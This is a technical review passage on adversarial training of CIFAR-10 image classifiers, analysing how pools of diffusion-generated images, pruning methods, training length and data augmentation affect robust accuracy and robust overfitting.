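| Generated images in the pool | Robust accuracy | Gain per doubling of the pool |
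|---|---|---|
| None | 54.37% | – |
| 50,000 | 55.71% | – |
| 100,000 | 58.85% | 3.14 |
| 200,000 | 59.91% | 1.06 |
| 500,000 | 62.76% | 2.16 |
| 1 million | 63.35% | 0.59 |
| 5 million | 64.05% | 0.30 |
| 10 million | 64.19% | 0.14 |
| 20 million | 64.27% | 0.08 |
| 50 million | 64.53% | 0.20 |

These are the accuracies of the checkpoint that did best on validation images. (With the smaller pools, the network had become several points worse by the end of training.)

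Training with a million generated images raised robust accuracy by nine points, and increasing the number to 50 million added another 1.2 points. Clean accuracy rose from 84.6% to 91.1% with the first million images and hardly changed with more. Using 100,000 images gave about half the gain of using 500,000. Carmon's group had found roughly the same proportion with photographs from the internet.

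The individual steps are less reliable than the overall trend. The steps from five to ten million and from ten to 20 million images are smaller than the standard deviation of about 0.17 points expected between two single runs. The total rise from five to 50 million is probably real, because at 0.48 points it is almost three times that standard deviation. The small gain between 100,000 and 200,000 images looks like chance, because accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack rose more evenly.

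The one million images were selected with an ordinary classifier and the five million were not, so the two sets differ in selection as well as size. A later experiment helps to separate these effects. *Large-Scale Dataset Pruning in Adversarial Training through Data Importance Extrapolation* (Nieth, Altstidl and colleagues, 2024) used the same network and training procedure with a million images chosen at random from the unselected five million. This network reached 63.13%, compared with 63.35% for the selected million. Selection therefore made little difference, and most of the 0.7-point gain from one to five million probably came from the additional images. Under the ℓ2 attack, the random million did better than the selected million, with 80.79% compared with 79.98%. These comparisons are between single runs from different groups, so small differences in setup could also have affected the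 results.

Gowal and colleagues had already varied the number of generated images in 2021, from 1,000 to a million, training without any original images. More images generally improved robustness, both for DDPM and for the older generator BigGAN. But even a million BigGAN images produced a far less robust network than the 50,000 originals did.

That sweep stopped at a million images, before the point where the gains in the later sweep became small. Gowal's group also trained networks with 100 million DDPM images. Compared with a million, this raised the robust accuracy of the WRN-28-10 from 60.73% to 63.38% and that of the WRN-70-16 from 63.58% to 66.10%. But the group also trained for 2,000 epochs instead of 400, so these gains can't be attributed to the extra images alone.

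### Pool, draws and training length

Wang's group expected the gains to level off after about 500,000 images because they thought a WRN-28-10 was too small to use more. They gave this as a reason for training the larger WRN-70-16 for their best results, and added that longer training can help. Based on a simple count, training length seems to matter more in this sweep than network size.

The number of draws from the pool depends only on the length of training and the real share. A 400-epoch run with 30% real images makes

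$$400 \times 50{,}000 \times 0.7 = 14 \text{ million}$$

draws, however large the pool is. If the program draws at random and may take the same image again, then m draws from a pool of N images are expected to include

$$N\left(1 - e^{-m/N}\right)$$

different ones. The table applies this formula to the sweep. These counts are a calculation from the published settings, not measurements by Wang's group.

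| Pool | Average draws per image | Different generated images seen |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 14 | 1.0 million |
| 5 million | 2.8 | 4.7 million |
| 10 million | 1.4 | 7.5 million |
| 20 million | 0.7 | 10.1 million |
| 50 million | 0.28 | 12.2 million |

About three quarters of the images in the largest pool were never used in training. Wang and colleagues do not say whether their program could repeat an image before it had used all the others. If it could not, the runs with pools of 20 and 50 million would both have used exactly 14 million different images and differed only by chance.

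Increasing the pool from five to 50 million images therefore gave the network only 2.6 times as many different images. Robust accuracy rose by about 0.35 points per doubling of the number of different images the network saw, compared with 0.14 points per doubling of the pool, so the sweep understates how useful additional images are. The returns still diminish. Between 100,000 and a million images, where the network saw every image many times, each doubling added about 1.4 points.

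Longer runs with the same network are a better test of whether it was too small. All the runs in the next table used a WRN-28-10, a batch size of 2,048 and a 20% share of real images. The accuracies come from Wang's group, and the numbers of draws and different images come from the same calculation as before.

| Pool | Epochs | Draws | Different generated images seen | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
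| 20 million | 400 | 16 million | 11.0 million | 63.69% |
| 5 million | 1,600 | 64 million | 5.0 million | 66.34% |
| 20 million | 1,600 | 64 million | 19.2 million | 67.14% |
| 50 million | 1,600 | 64 million | 36.1 million | 67.17% |
| 20 million | 2,400 | 96 million | 19.8 million | 67.31% |

The small network never got above 64.53% in the 400-epoch sweep, but this was clearly not its limit, because it reached more than 67% with longer training. The gain from increasing the pool from five to 20 million images also grew, from 0.22 points in the 400-epoch sweep to 0.80 points at 1,600 epochs.

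However, increasing the number of generated images from 20 to 50 million at 1,600 epochs added only 0.03 points. The number of different images drawn during training nearly doubled, so too few draws cannot explain the small gain. The network may have been too small by then, or the additional images may have been too similar to the earlier ones for it to learn anything from them.

Repeating the sweep with a larger network would help to decide between these explanations, but Wang and colleagues do not report one. The available comparisons conflict. In their experiments, the WRN-70-16 gained 5.2 points between the shortest run with a million images and the long run with 50 million, while the WRN-28-10 gained 3.8. This is what one would expect if the smaller network were running out of capacity, but the larger network also had the longer final run, of 2,000 epochs instead of 1,600. In experiments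 by Gowal's group, both networks trained for the same time, and the smaller one gained slightly more.

Wang's group also found that accuracy on the training images fell as the pool of generated images grew. This would happen if the network were too small, but it would also happen even if the network were large enough, because it trains on each image less often and has less chance to memorize it.

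The highest accuracy in the table comes from training on 20 million images for 2,400 epochs. It is 0.14 points above the result for 50 million images and 1,600 epochs, a difference too small to show that the smaller pool was better. It does show that 50% more training made up for using little more than half as many different images. The benefit of longer training is even clearer in the run with five million images, which used fewer than half as many different images as the 400-epoch run with 20 million, but lasted four times as long and reached an accuracy 2.7 points higher.

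For this reason, a reader learns little about a run from a description such as "trained on 50 million images" unless it also includes the number of epochs.

The number of draws also limits the useful size of the pool, since a run cannot use more generated images than it draws. For a 400-epoch run with 30% real images, that limit is 14 million, and five million images already come within half a point of the best result. Someone with spare computing time would do better to train for longer than to generate more images.

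### Pruning a large pool

Since pools can contain many millions of images, several researchers have tried to find out which images matter most. Any such method should be compared with a random subset of the same size, which is hard to beat when the pool is large. In Wang's sweep, training with one million images instead of five million was only 0.7 points worse.

Nieth's group tested a method of this kind on two million EDM images from Wang's pool and removed half of them. They rated an image's importance by the standard deviation of the network's confidence in the correct class, calculated over windows of ten epochs and averaged over the adversarial training run.

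Computing the score directly for every image would require training on the whole pool first, which the score is meant to avoid, so the group computed it for only 100,000 generated images and the CIFAR-10 originals. It then gave every other image the average score of its nearest neighbors among these, using the features of an existing image-recognition network to find the neighbors.

| How the million images were chosen | Robust accuracy, ℓ∞ | Robust accuracy, ℓ2 |
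|---|---|---|
| Importance score, same number from each class | 63.56% | 81.28% |
| Importance score, classes not balanced | 62.29% | 80.89% |
| At random | 63.13% | 80.79% |

With balanced classes, the score beat random choice by 0.43 points under the ℓ∞ attack and 0.49 under the ℓ2 attack. Without balancing, it did worse than random choice under ℓ∞, so balancing the classes mattered more than the score. A second score based on the same fluctuations did slightly better under ℓ2, at 81.38%, but the group did not test it under ℓ∞.

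Nieth and colleagues did not train on all two million images, so their experiment does not show how much pruning reduced accuracy. Wang's sweep suggests that training on the full pool would have improved accuracy only slightly, so any selection method would have little extra accuracy to preserve.

A smaller test shows how rough the estimated scores are. A network trained with 50,000 generated images reached 53.32% robust accuracy. When the group removed half of the images, accuracy fell to 48.52% with directly computed scores, 45.37% with random removal and 42.11% with estimated scores. When the group removed only a quarter, estimated scores did better than random removal, at 50.39% against 47.95%. Randomly removing half of the images lowered accuracy by about eight points here, which shows why results from small pools don't carry over to large ones.

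Pruning mainly saves storage, unless a smaller pool also allows training to stop earlier. A 400-epoch run processes 20 million images whether the pool holds one million or two, so pruning alone does not make training faster. The discarded images also have to be generated before they can be pruned.

### Selecting or generating images near the decision boundary

In *Efficient Semi-Supervised Adversarial Training via Latent Clustering-Based Data Reduction*, Ghosh, Xu and Zhang (2025) also try to reduce training time. They argue that the most useful images are those a classifier cannot clearly assign to one class, because a small change can move them across the boundary between two classes.

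To find these images, they pass the pool through an ordinary classifier and cluster the features from its next-to-last layer. For each image, they measure the distance d₁ to the nearest cluster center and d₂ to the second nearest. A small difference d₂ − d₁ means the image lies almost midway between two clusters. Choosing only such images led to overfitting, so they add randomly chosen ones. When they kept a fifth of the pool, the best mixture had 40% ambiguous images.

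They also tried to avoid generating images that they would later throw away. For this, they trained an existing DDPM for a few more epochs with the loss

$$L = L_{\text{DDPM}} + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\,[\,d_2 - d_1\,]$$

The first term is the usual denoising loss. The second, computed on images after a single denoising step, rewards the generator for producing ambiguous images. Too much of this extra training made the images worse and less varied.

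The table gives robust accuracies under AutoAttack for a WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-10, with an attack limit of 0.031 (about 8/255). The network reached 49.2% without generated images and 58.4% with the full pool of a million DDPM images.

| Generated images used | Random choice | Selected near the boundary | Generated near the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 49.6% | 52.5% | 53.1% |
| 100,000 | 52.6% | 55.8% | 55.6% |
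| 200,000 | 54.2% | 57.2% | 57.4% |

With 80% of the pool removed, careful selection kept 87% of the gain from generated images, while random selection kept 54%. On SVHN, accuracy under an attack about half the usual size was 74.8% with a carefully selected tenth of the pool, 72.4% with a random tenth, and 75.2% with the whole pool.

These improvements over random choice are much larger than those of Nieth's group. One likely reason is that Ghosh and colleagues kept at most 200,000 images, and the number of images still matters a great deal in that range. In Wang's sweep, training on 200,000 images gave a result 3.4 points lower than training on a million.

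Most of the reported saving in time comes from shorter training. Ghosh and colleagues give 61.0 hours on one A100 processor for the full pool and 15.7 hours for 200,000 specially generated images, but the first run lasted 400 epochs and the second only 100. The shorter training saved about 43 of the 45 hours, and generating fewer images saved only two or three. The full-pool run had reached 55.9% when the group stopped it at 100 epochs. At equal training length, the specially generated images were thus 1.5 points better, which is a real advantage but a smaller one than one might infer from the fourfold saving.

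Ghosh and colleagues also used a weaker training setup than the one used to set the records. With a million DDPM images and the same architecture, Gowal's group had reached 60.73%, more than two points higher. Ghosh and colleagues note that their selection method needs careful tuning, and they did not test it on EDM images or on pools of tens of millions. The gain could well be smaller there, because a large pool already contains many ambiguous images.

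Their results also raise doubts about the selection step in the original recipe, which instead keeps the images that an ordinary classifier is most confident about. Even simply favoring the images the classifier was least confident about did slightly better than random choice, at 55.0% compared with 54.2% for 200,000 images. Together with the random million that matched Wang's selected million, this suggests that keeping only the images classified most confidently has little benefit when the generator is good.

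### Using the generator's features as well as its images

Training on the generator's features as well as its images can reduce the number of images needed. Huang and colleagues added a loss term that pulls the classifier's features toward those of the EDM network. With one million images and 400 epochs, this term raised the WRN-28-10's robust accuracy from 63.35% to 64.09%. In Wang's sweep, a similar gain required between five and ten million images. With 20 million images and 2,400 epochs, the term raised robust accuracy from 67.31% to 67.86%, above the 67.17% that Wang's group got from 50 million images and 1,600 epochs.

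The benefit seems to come from the network's training as an image generator. When Huang's group replaced its features with those of a similar network trained to classify noisy images, robust accuracy with a million images fell to 62.62%, below the result without any extra term.

However, the features cannot replace the images. Without generated images, the extra term raised a slightly larger network, WRN-34-10, from 55.27% to 57.71%. The smaller WRN-28-10 scored more than five points higher with a million generated images and no extra term.

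## Experiments on robust overfitting

When a network is adversarially trained on only CIFAR-10's 50,000 original images, its robust test accuracy peaks early and then falls by eight or nine points as training continues. This is called robust overfitting. With half a million or more EDM-generated images in the training set, the fall disappears, at least for training runs of the lengths tried so far.

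### The drop and the early-stopping remedy

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment of Mądry's group and tracked the network's test accuracy throughout training. They cut the learning rate at epochs 100 and 150. Robust accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack reached 56.8% shortly after the first cut. By the end of training it had dropped to 48.6%, although the loss on attacked training images had kept falling.

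Ordinary networks rarely get worse on the test set, even when they fit their training images perfectly, so the usual practice is to train for as long as possible. In adversarial training, Rice and colleagues found that robust test accuracy peaked and then fell on every dataset they tested. The drop was 6.6 points on SVHN, 6.7 on CIFAR-100 and 22.8 on ImageNet, where the attack limit was 4/255. Lowering the learning rate more gradually smoothed the accuracy curve but did not prevent the drop. Wider networks had higher accuracy both at their peak and at the end of training, but they still lost accuracy after the peak.

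The remedy for robust overfitting is early stopping, or keeping the checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) that did best on held-out images. With 1,000 training images held out, the checkpoint chosen this way for a small ResNet-18 reached 53.1% robust accuracy, compared with 53.3% for the checkpoint that did best on the test set.

Early stopping also changed how researchers saw earlier progress. Plain PGD training with a well-chosen checkpoint reached 57.7% robust accuracy, slightly above the 56.6% that Zhang's group had reported for TRADES with the same architecture and attack. TRADES needed early stopping too, since its robust accuracy in Rice's reproduction fell from 55.9% to 49.4% when training ran to the end.

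### How the drop shrinks as the pool grows

In their pool-size sweep, Wang and colleagues also recorded how far each network's accuracy fell from its peak. They trained every network for 400 epochs and measured the accuracies below under a 40-step PGD attack.

| Generated images | Best epoch | Best accuracy | Last accuracy | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91 | 55.66% | 46.47% | 9.19 |
| 50,000 | 171 | 56.96% | 50.02% | 6.94 |
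| 100,000 | 274 | 59.85% | 54.95% | 4.90 |
| 200,000 | 365 | 61.69% | 60.32% | 1.37 |
| 500,000 | 395 | 63.85% | 63.69% | 0.16 |
| 1 million | 394 | 64.67% | 64.50% | 0.17 |
| 50 million | 395 | 65.35% | 65.23% | 0.12 |

The drop from best to last accuracy shrinks steadily up to 500,000 images and then stays at about a tenth of a point. This remaining drop is probably meaningless, because the best accuracy is the highest value at any time during training, so the last accuracy can equal it but never exceed it. Under AutoAttack, the last checkpoint with a million images was 0.15 points better than the checkpoint chosen on validation images.

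The sweep also shows that half of the benefit of generated images at the end of training is protection against overfitting. At that point, the network trained with a million generated images was 18 points more robust under AutoAttack than the network trained with none. Stopping the second network early would have recovered nine of those points with almost no extra computation. The other nine come from higher peak robustness, which early stopping cannot provide.

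### Training for longer

In a second experiment, Wang's group varied the length of training, both without generated images and with 20 million of them. They stretched the learning-rate schedule to fit the length of each run and measured accuracy under AutoAttack.

| Generated images | Epochs | Best epoch | Early-stopped accuracy | Last accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 400 | 86 | 54.57% | 44.89% |
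| None | 800 | 88 | 53.13% | 44.58% |
| 20 million | 400 | 370 | 63.69% | 63.84% |
| 20 million | 800 | 755 | 65.66% | 65.63% |
| 20 million | 1,200 | 1,154 | 66.31% | 66.60% |
| 20 million | 1,600 | 1,593 | 67.14% | 67.10% |
| 20 million | 2,000 | 1,978 | 67.22% | 67.17% |
| 20 million | 2,400 | 2,358 | 67.31% | 67.30% |

Without generated images, doubling the length of training did not help, because the network peaked before epoch 90 either way. With 20 million generated images, the best checkpoint always came near the end of training, and the longest run was 3.6 points better than the shortest. The learning rate schedule helps produce a late peak, because the rate falls toward zero at the end of each run. But it cannot be the whole explanation, since the runs without generated images used the same kind of schedule and peaked early.

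Going from 400 to 800 epochs added two points, while the last 800 epochs added 0.17, about the size of the random variation between two runs. The curve had nearly flattened by 1,600 epochs but had not started to fall.

Early stopping therefore matters little with a large pool of generated images. Wang and colleagues still kept it as the default, which seems sensible because someone with only 100,000 generated images would lose about five points without it.

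### Why adversarially trained networks overfit

The simplest explanation for robust overfitting is that 50,000 images are too few. A network that trains on the same images hundreds of times eventually fits details that don't carry over to new ones. If so, any large supply of suitable images should help. Rebuffi and colleagues found that the drop in robust accuracy disappeared when they added the half million internet photographs that Carmon's group had collected.

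Adding many generated images does not always prevent robust overfitting, however. Rebuffi's group also tried a million images from each of three generators. After the group cut the learning rate, robust accuracy still fell with images from BigGAN or the variational autoencoder VDVAE, but not with images from DDPM. The group had tuned the proportion of real images separately for each generator, so the runs may also have differed in how often they repeated the real images.

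A more specific explanation is that a minority of the training images causes robust overfitting. In *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, Lee and Chung (2026) trained 60 networks per architecture, using six robust training methods with ten random seeds each. They took every network at its peak, before it overfitted, and looked for CIFAR-10 training images that all 60 got wrong. They found 5,217 for ResNet-18 but only 1,697 for the larger WRN-28-10, so most of the 5,217 images are too hard only for the smaller network.

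Lee and Chung then built training sets by replacing up to 20% of the reliably learned images with hard ones. The more hard images a set contained, the more the ResNet-18 overfitted. They also proved a version of this for a two-layer network on artificial data. In the proof, the network first learns the pattern shared by the easy examples, which then contribute less to the updates, while the hard examples continue to change the weights. Because the network cannot represent the hard examples' true pattern, it can lower its loss only by memorizing the random noise in each one, and an attacker can exploit the resulting sensitivity to noise. Lee and Chung built this inability into the model, so the proof shows that the mechanism is possible. The experiments with altered training sets are better evidence that it occurs in real networks.

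Other work points the same way:

- *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2026) also concludes that adversarial training learns hard examples mainly by memorization, and that they become harder as the attack limit grows.
- *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) shows severe overfitting at the usual limit of 8/255 and much less at 2/255, as one would expect if stronger attacks create more hard examples. The paper's own explanation is in terms of features that several classes share.
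- *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* (2021) blames the labels, which demand full confidence in one class for every image, however ambiguous the attack has made it.

The attack may change some images enough to make their labels wrong. Bartoldson and colleagues show a picture of a horse that the ordinary ten-step training attack turned into something between a horse and a dog. The network is still trained to classify it as a horse, which it can do by memorizing the picture. However, this is a single example, and they did not measure how common such images are in training.

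One result from Wang's group may be compatible with the hard-example explanation, though it seems to contradict it. Without generated images, the training loss approached zero and robust accuracy was nearly 60 points higher on training images than on test images. As the pool of generated images grew, training accuracy fell and test accuracy rose. The group concluded that some of EDM's images are hard to classify robustly and that these make the network more robust. Hard examples could still be harmful when the network has time to memorize them, but a large enough pool might make them harmless or even useful because each one would come up too rarely to be memorized.

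In the 2,400-epoch run, 20% of the images in each batch were real, so the model trained on each real image about 480 times. In the shorter run without generated images, which lost almost ten points, it trained on each one only 400 times. Repeating the real images is therefore not enough to cause overfitting. Perhaps weights that fit the noise in one real image do worse on the many less familiar images in the same batch, so training keeps correcting those weights.

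### Remedies that add no images

Rice and colleagues tested several standard methods for reducing overfitting on a ResNet-18. The table shows robust accuracy under ten-step PGD, with each method at its best setting.

| Method | Best checkpoint | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 penalty on the weights | 51.4% | 47.0% |
| ℓ2 penalty on the weights | 53.6% | 44.8% |
| Cutout (blanking out part of each image) | 53.3% | 51.2% |
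| Mixup | 53.7% | 50.9% |
| 500,000 internet photographs | 59.8% | 52.9% |

Early stopping alone gave 53.1%. None of the first four methods improved on that by more than 0.6 points, even at its best checkpoint, while the photographs raised peak accuracy by more than six points. The low final figure for the photographs is misleading because accuracy swung by several points between epochs. Rice's group attributes the gap between the peak and final figures to these swings, not to overfitting.

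Later remedies did better than early stopping. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020) perturbs the weights as well as the images. Before each update, the method shifts the weights slightly in a direction that raises the loss, so that training favors weights that still work well after small changes. Wang and colleagues list this method at 56.17% under AutoAttack with a WRN-34-10, compared with 53.42% for early stopping with a wider network. With a million EDM images, the smaller WRN-28-10 reached 63.35%. Making the weight shift much stronger would not close this gap, because *Robust Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training* (2022) found that large shifts lower even the best robust accuracy. The paper suggests that the network then uses too much of its capacity to resist changes to its weights.

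Weight averaging and label smoothing are also common remedies. But Rebuffi and colleagues found that networks with averaged weights still overfit, because the older, better weights gradually count for less in the average. Although Wang's recipe uses both techniques, its runs without generated images still lost eight to ten points.

Distillation replaces the fixed labels with the predictions of a trained robust network, called the teacher. Lee and Chung found that a network can be its own teacher. Predictions from its best checkpoint reduced overfitting in a second round of training, while those from its last checkpoint increased it.

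A more robust teacher is not necessarily a better one. One teacher tested was the WRN-70-16 that Gowal's group had trained on 100 million DDPM images. Across five distillation methods, its students fell by an average of 7.23 points from their peaks and finished at 40.7% under AutoAttack. Students of a teacher whose predictions on hard images were much less confident fell by only 0.53 points and finished at 50.6%. So confident labels from a network trained on generated images do not protect a student from robust overfitting as the images themselves would.

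A 2025 result suggests that the training objective, and not just a shortage of images, is partly responsible for robust overfitting. In the usual formulation, the attack maximizes the same loss that the network minimizes. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) instead has the attack search directly for a change that makes the network choose a wrong class, and reports that this eliminates robust overfitting without extra data. Generated images, however, both prevent the drop in robust accuracy and raise its peak, which is the larger achievement. Huang and colleagues (2026) still call Wang's recipe arguably the most effective approach to robust overfitting.

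### Removed or only postponed?

The timing of the peaks in Wang's sweep suggests that generated images postpone overfitting. Dividing the number of images processed up to the best epoch by the number of different images available, originals included, gives the average number of times each image had been used when accuracy peaked. This average was 91 without generated images, 86 with a pool of 50,000, 91 with 100,000 and 73 with 200,000. The two longer runs without generated images peaked at 86 and 88, even though they had made far fewer updates because their batches were four times as large.

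This is a rough calculation from the published settings, based on single runs, and it averages over original and generated images, which are drawn at different rates. Still, it suggests that networks start to overfit after roughly 70 to 90 uses of each image. The runs that showed no drop were all well below that. With 500,000 generated images, training for 400 epochs uses each image 36 times. The 2,400-epoch run averaged only six uses per image, and about five per generated image. Even the 10,000-epoch run behind the 2025 record averaged about ten.

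Lee and Chung's theory also predicts that the number of training steps before a network memorizes noise grows in proportion to the number of training images. But the theorem assumes far more input dimensions than CIFAR-10 has, so it supports the idea that more images delay memorization, not a particular number of epochs.

On the other hand, a network with 36 million parameters may be unable to memorize 20 million images however long it trains, in which case the drop would never occur. An experiment requiring fairly little compute could help distinguish these possibilities. With a pool of 500,000 images, a run would reach 90 uses per image after about 1,000 epochs, so training for 2,400 epochs should produce a clear drop if overfitting is only postponed. Nobody appears to have published such a run.

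More data can stop helping even when images are rarely repeated. Bartoldson and colleagues used almost every image only once in the runs for their scaling laws, and found that occasional repeats made no noticeable difference. Even so, their third fitted formula needs a term that makes the benefit of more data run out early when the images are poor. They call this overfitting too, but in the formula the loss levels off without rising again. It is better understood as a mismatch between generated and real images, which neither early stopping nor more images from the same generator can correct.

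## Experiments on data augmentation alongside generated images

Data augmentation, an older way to get more out of a small dataset, randomly alters each training image every time it is used. Without generated images, the best augmentations raise the robust accuracy of an adversarially trained network on CIFAR-10 by about three percentage points. When the training set includes a million diffusion-generated images, most of that gain disappears, and some augmentations seem to slightly harm smaller networks.

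### The augmentations

Almost all adversarial training on CIFAR-10 already includes the random padding and cropping of the standard recipe (pad-and-crop), often with mirroring. Researchers have tested several stronger augmentations:

- **Cutout** covers a square, typically 16 pixels wide, with the dataset's average color.
- **CutMix** pastes a patch from a second image over the first and divides the label by area. If part of a truck covers a quarter of a frog picture, the target is 75% frog and 25% truck.
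- **MixUp** blends two whole images and mixes their labels in the same proportion.
- **AutoAugment** applies combinations of changes, such as rotations and color shifts, that an automated search found useful for ordinary classification.
- **RandAugment** draws changes at random from a similar list and has only two settings, the number of changes and their strength.
- **IDBH** (improved diversity and balanced hardness) is a 2023 scheme designed for adversarial training.

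The program should augment an image before attacking it. Pasting a patch over an attacked image removes part of the perturbation, which makes the training attack much weaker.

### Why weight averaging made augmentation useful

Before 2021, several groups had concluded that no augmentation beyond pad-and-crop improved robustness. Rice's group, for example, found that Cutout and MixUp hardly improved on early stopping. Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021) showed in *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness* that these and other augmentations do help when combined with weight averaging. They trained ten WRN-28-10 networks with pad-and-crop and ten with CutMix, all without extra data. Robust accuracy was 54.44% ± 0.39 with pad-and-crop and 57.50% ± 0.24 with CutMix, so chance cannot explain the difference. MixUp added only about one point.

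Their explanation treats the averaged network as an ensemble, a group of networks that vote on each image. After t updates, the averaged weights are approximately

$$\theta' = (1-\tau)\sum_{k \ge 0} \tau^k\, \theta_{t-k}$$

If the network's output f changed linearly with its weights, averaging the weights would be the same as averaging the predictions of all the earlier versions:

$$f(x;\theta') \approx (1-\tau)\sum_{k \ge 0} \tau^k f(x;\theta_{t-k})$$

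An ensemble works best when its members are about equally accurate but make different mistakes. With pad-and-crop, robust overfitting makes the later versions of the network worse, and they make the average worse too. With CutMix, robust accuracy stays level after the learning rate drops. Rebuffi and colleagues compared three versions from one CutMix run on the 10,000 test images. On average, each version made 888 errors that neither of the others made.

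The best averaging length also fits this account. CutMix worked best with τ = 0.999, the longest average tested, which covers roughly the last 1,000 updates. Pad-and-crop worked best with τ = 0.9925, or about 130 updates. True ensembles also helped CutMix more. Combining two separately trained CutMix networks raised robust accuracy by 3.82 points over a single one, compared with 1.25 points for two pad-and-crop networks.

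The explanation has some weak points. Rebuffi's group supports the linearity assumption by noting that adversarially trained networks tend to be locally linear. But this usually means linear with respect to changes in the image, while the formula requires linearity with respect to changes in the weights. One result also fits the explanation poorly. Weight averaging raised robust accuracy by 7.47 points (from 42.27% to 49.74%) with no augmentation, not even pad-and-crop, but by only 0.78 points with pad-and-crop, although overfitting should be at least as severe without augmentation.

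The type of augmentation also matters. MixUp worked best when it barely changed the image, whereas Cutout and CutMix worked best with patches about 20 pixels wide, which cover more than a third of the picture. Rebuffi and colleagues suggest that MixUp's blending destroys fine detail everywhere, while a patch leaves the detail around it intact. Removing three harmful operations from RandAugment, of which color inversion was especially harmful, raised robust accuracy from 55.46% to 56.51%. Combining this reduced RandAugment with CutMix gave 58.09%, the best result for a WRN-28-10 in that study.

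### CutMix with DDPM images and with photographs

Rebuffi and colleagues also tested CutMix with a million DDPM images and with the half million internet photographs that Carmon's group collected. The table shows robust accuracy with pad-and-crop and with CutMix, and the difference in percentage points.

| Benchmark and network | No extra images | 1 million DDPM images | 500,000 photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
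| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, WRN-28-10 | 54.44% → 57.50% (+3.06) | 60.73% → 60.73% (0.00) | 63.05% → 62.06% (−0.99) |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, WRN-70-16 | 57.17% → 60.07% (+2.90) | 63.58% → 64.20% (+0.62) | 65.88% → 66.56% (+0.68) |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, WRN-28-10 | 72.56% → 76.12% (+3.56) | 77.37% → 78.69% (+1.32) | 80.08% → 80.96% (+0.88) |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, WRN-70-16 | 74.50% → 76.66% (+2.16) | 78.31% → 80.38% (+2.07) | 81.04% → 82.23% (+1.19) |
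| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, WRN-28-10 | 28.75% → 30.50% (+1.75) | 31.23% → 32.85% (+1.62) | – |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, WRN-70-16 | 30.62% → 33.24% (+2.62) | 33.93% → 35.28% (+1.35) | – |
| SVHN, ℓ∞, WRN-28-10 | 56.83% → 57.32% (+0.49) | 60.90% → 61.09% (+0.19) | – |

(The group used a slightly different set of attacks from AutoAttack, so the CIFAR-100 figures are up to 0.8 points higher than the AutoAttack results for the same networks.)

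In every row, CutMix adds less when the training set includes extra images. On CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞ attack, it doesn't improve the robust accuracy of the smaller network, a WRN-28-10, with DDPM images, and lowers it by a point with photographs. The group expected this because new images should be more useful than altered copies of old ones, which mostly stay close to the originals. They also think the WRN-28-10 is too small to benefit fully from so much extra data. The larger network still gains about 0.6 points, but each figure is the better of only two runs, so this gain could be partly luck.

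CutMix looks better on the other measures. With DDPM images, it adds one to two points under ℓ2 attack and on CIFAR-100, even for the smaller network. It also raised that network's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 85.97% to 87.33% in the ℓ∞ experiment. The small gain on SVHN is unsurprising, because SVHN images often show several digits and a pasted patch can easily cover the labeled one.

### The comparison with EDM images

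In 2023, Wang and colleagues compared six augmentations using a WRN-28-10 and a million EDM images. "Common" in the table means pad-and-crop with mirroring.

| Augmentation | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, 40-step PGD | Robust accuracy, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 91.12% | 64.61% | 63.35% |
| Cutout | 91.25% | 64.54% | 63.30% |
| IDBH | 91.08% | 64.41% | 63.24% |
| RandAugment | 91.14% | 64.39% | 63.12% |
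| AutoAugment | 91.23% | 64.07% | 62.86% |
| CutMix | 91.08% | 64.34% | 62.81% |

None of the stronger augmentations improved robust accuracy, not even IDBH, which Wang's group describes as the best of them when there is no extra data.

The results differ by at most 0.54 points. The common augmentation figure appears to be the average of the group's five repeated runs, which had a standard deviation of 0.12 points. If the other augmentations vary as much, chance would typically move a single run about 0.13 points from that average. Cutout and IDBH are therefore indistinguishable from common augmentation, and RandAugment is borderline. AutoAugment and CutMix are about four standard deviations lower, so they probably did some harm. It is unclear which of these two is worse, because AutoAugment did worse than CutMix under plain PGD.

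### Why the two groups' results differ

The results of Rebuffi et al. (2021) and Wang et al. (2023) conflict less than they seem to. Both papers tested CutMix on CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞ attack, using a WRN-28-10 and a million generated images. CutMix made no difference in the 2021 test and lowered the result by half a point in the 2023 test. The 2021 gains with generated images came in experiments with a larger network, other datasets and ℓ2 attacks, none of which the 2023 comparison covers. The 2023 results therefore don't show that augmentation never helps alongside diffusion images.

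Differences in implementation could explain the remaining half point. In *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, Pang and colleagues (2022) trained on a million DDPM images with a PyTorch reimplementation of the DeepMind code. They left out CutMix because its effect seemed to depend on how the program divides its work among processors, and said this needed further study. Wang and colleagues later used the same reimplementation.

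Pang's group gives no mechanism, but batch normalization is a plausible one. This network component rescales features using statistics from the images that a processor handles together. The 2021 runs without extra data split each batch of 512 images over 32 processor cores, so each core handled 16 images. Unless the cores shared their statistics, a few unusual CutMix images could have shifted a core's statistics noticeably.

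Such details can matter a lot, as the DeepMind group's results show. AutoAugment and RandAugment made networks less robust than pad-and-crop did in the March 2021 preprint, but about a point more robust in the later conference paper. For RandAugment, the group used a version from another software library, because a low strength setting in the original code could still produce very strong changes. But the PyTorch program reproduces the DeepMind baseline. Without generated images, Wang's group reached 54.37% with a WRN-28-10 and common augmentation, almost exactly the 54.44% of the DeepMind networks, so any problem would have to be specific to the stronger augmentations.

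The generators also differ, and CutMix might help more with DDPM images than with EDM's class-conditional ones because it softens every label, which might limit the damage from wrong pseudo-labels. This would fit the gains on CIFAR-100, where the labeling classifier made the most mistakes. But CutMix helped about as much on CIFAR-100 without generated images, when all the labels came from the original dataset, so wrong pseudo-labels can't be the main reason it works.

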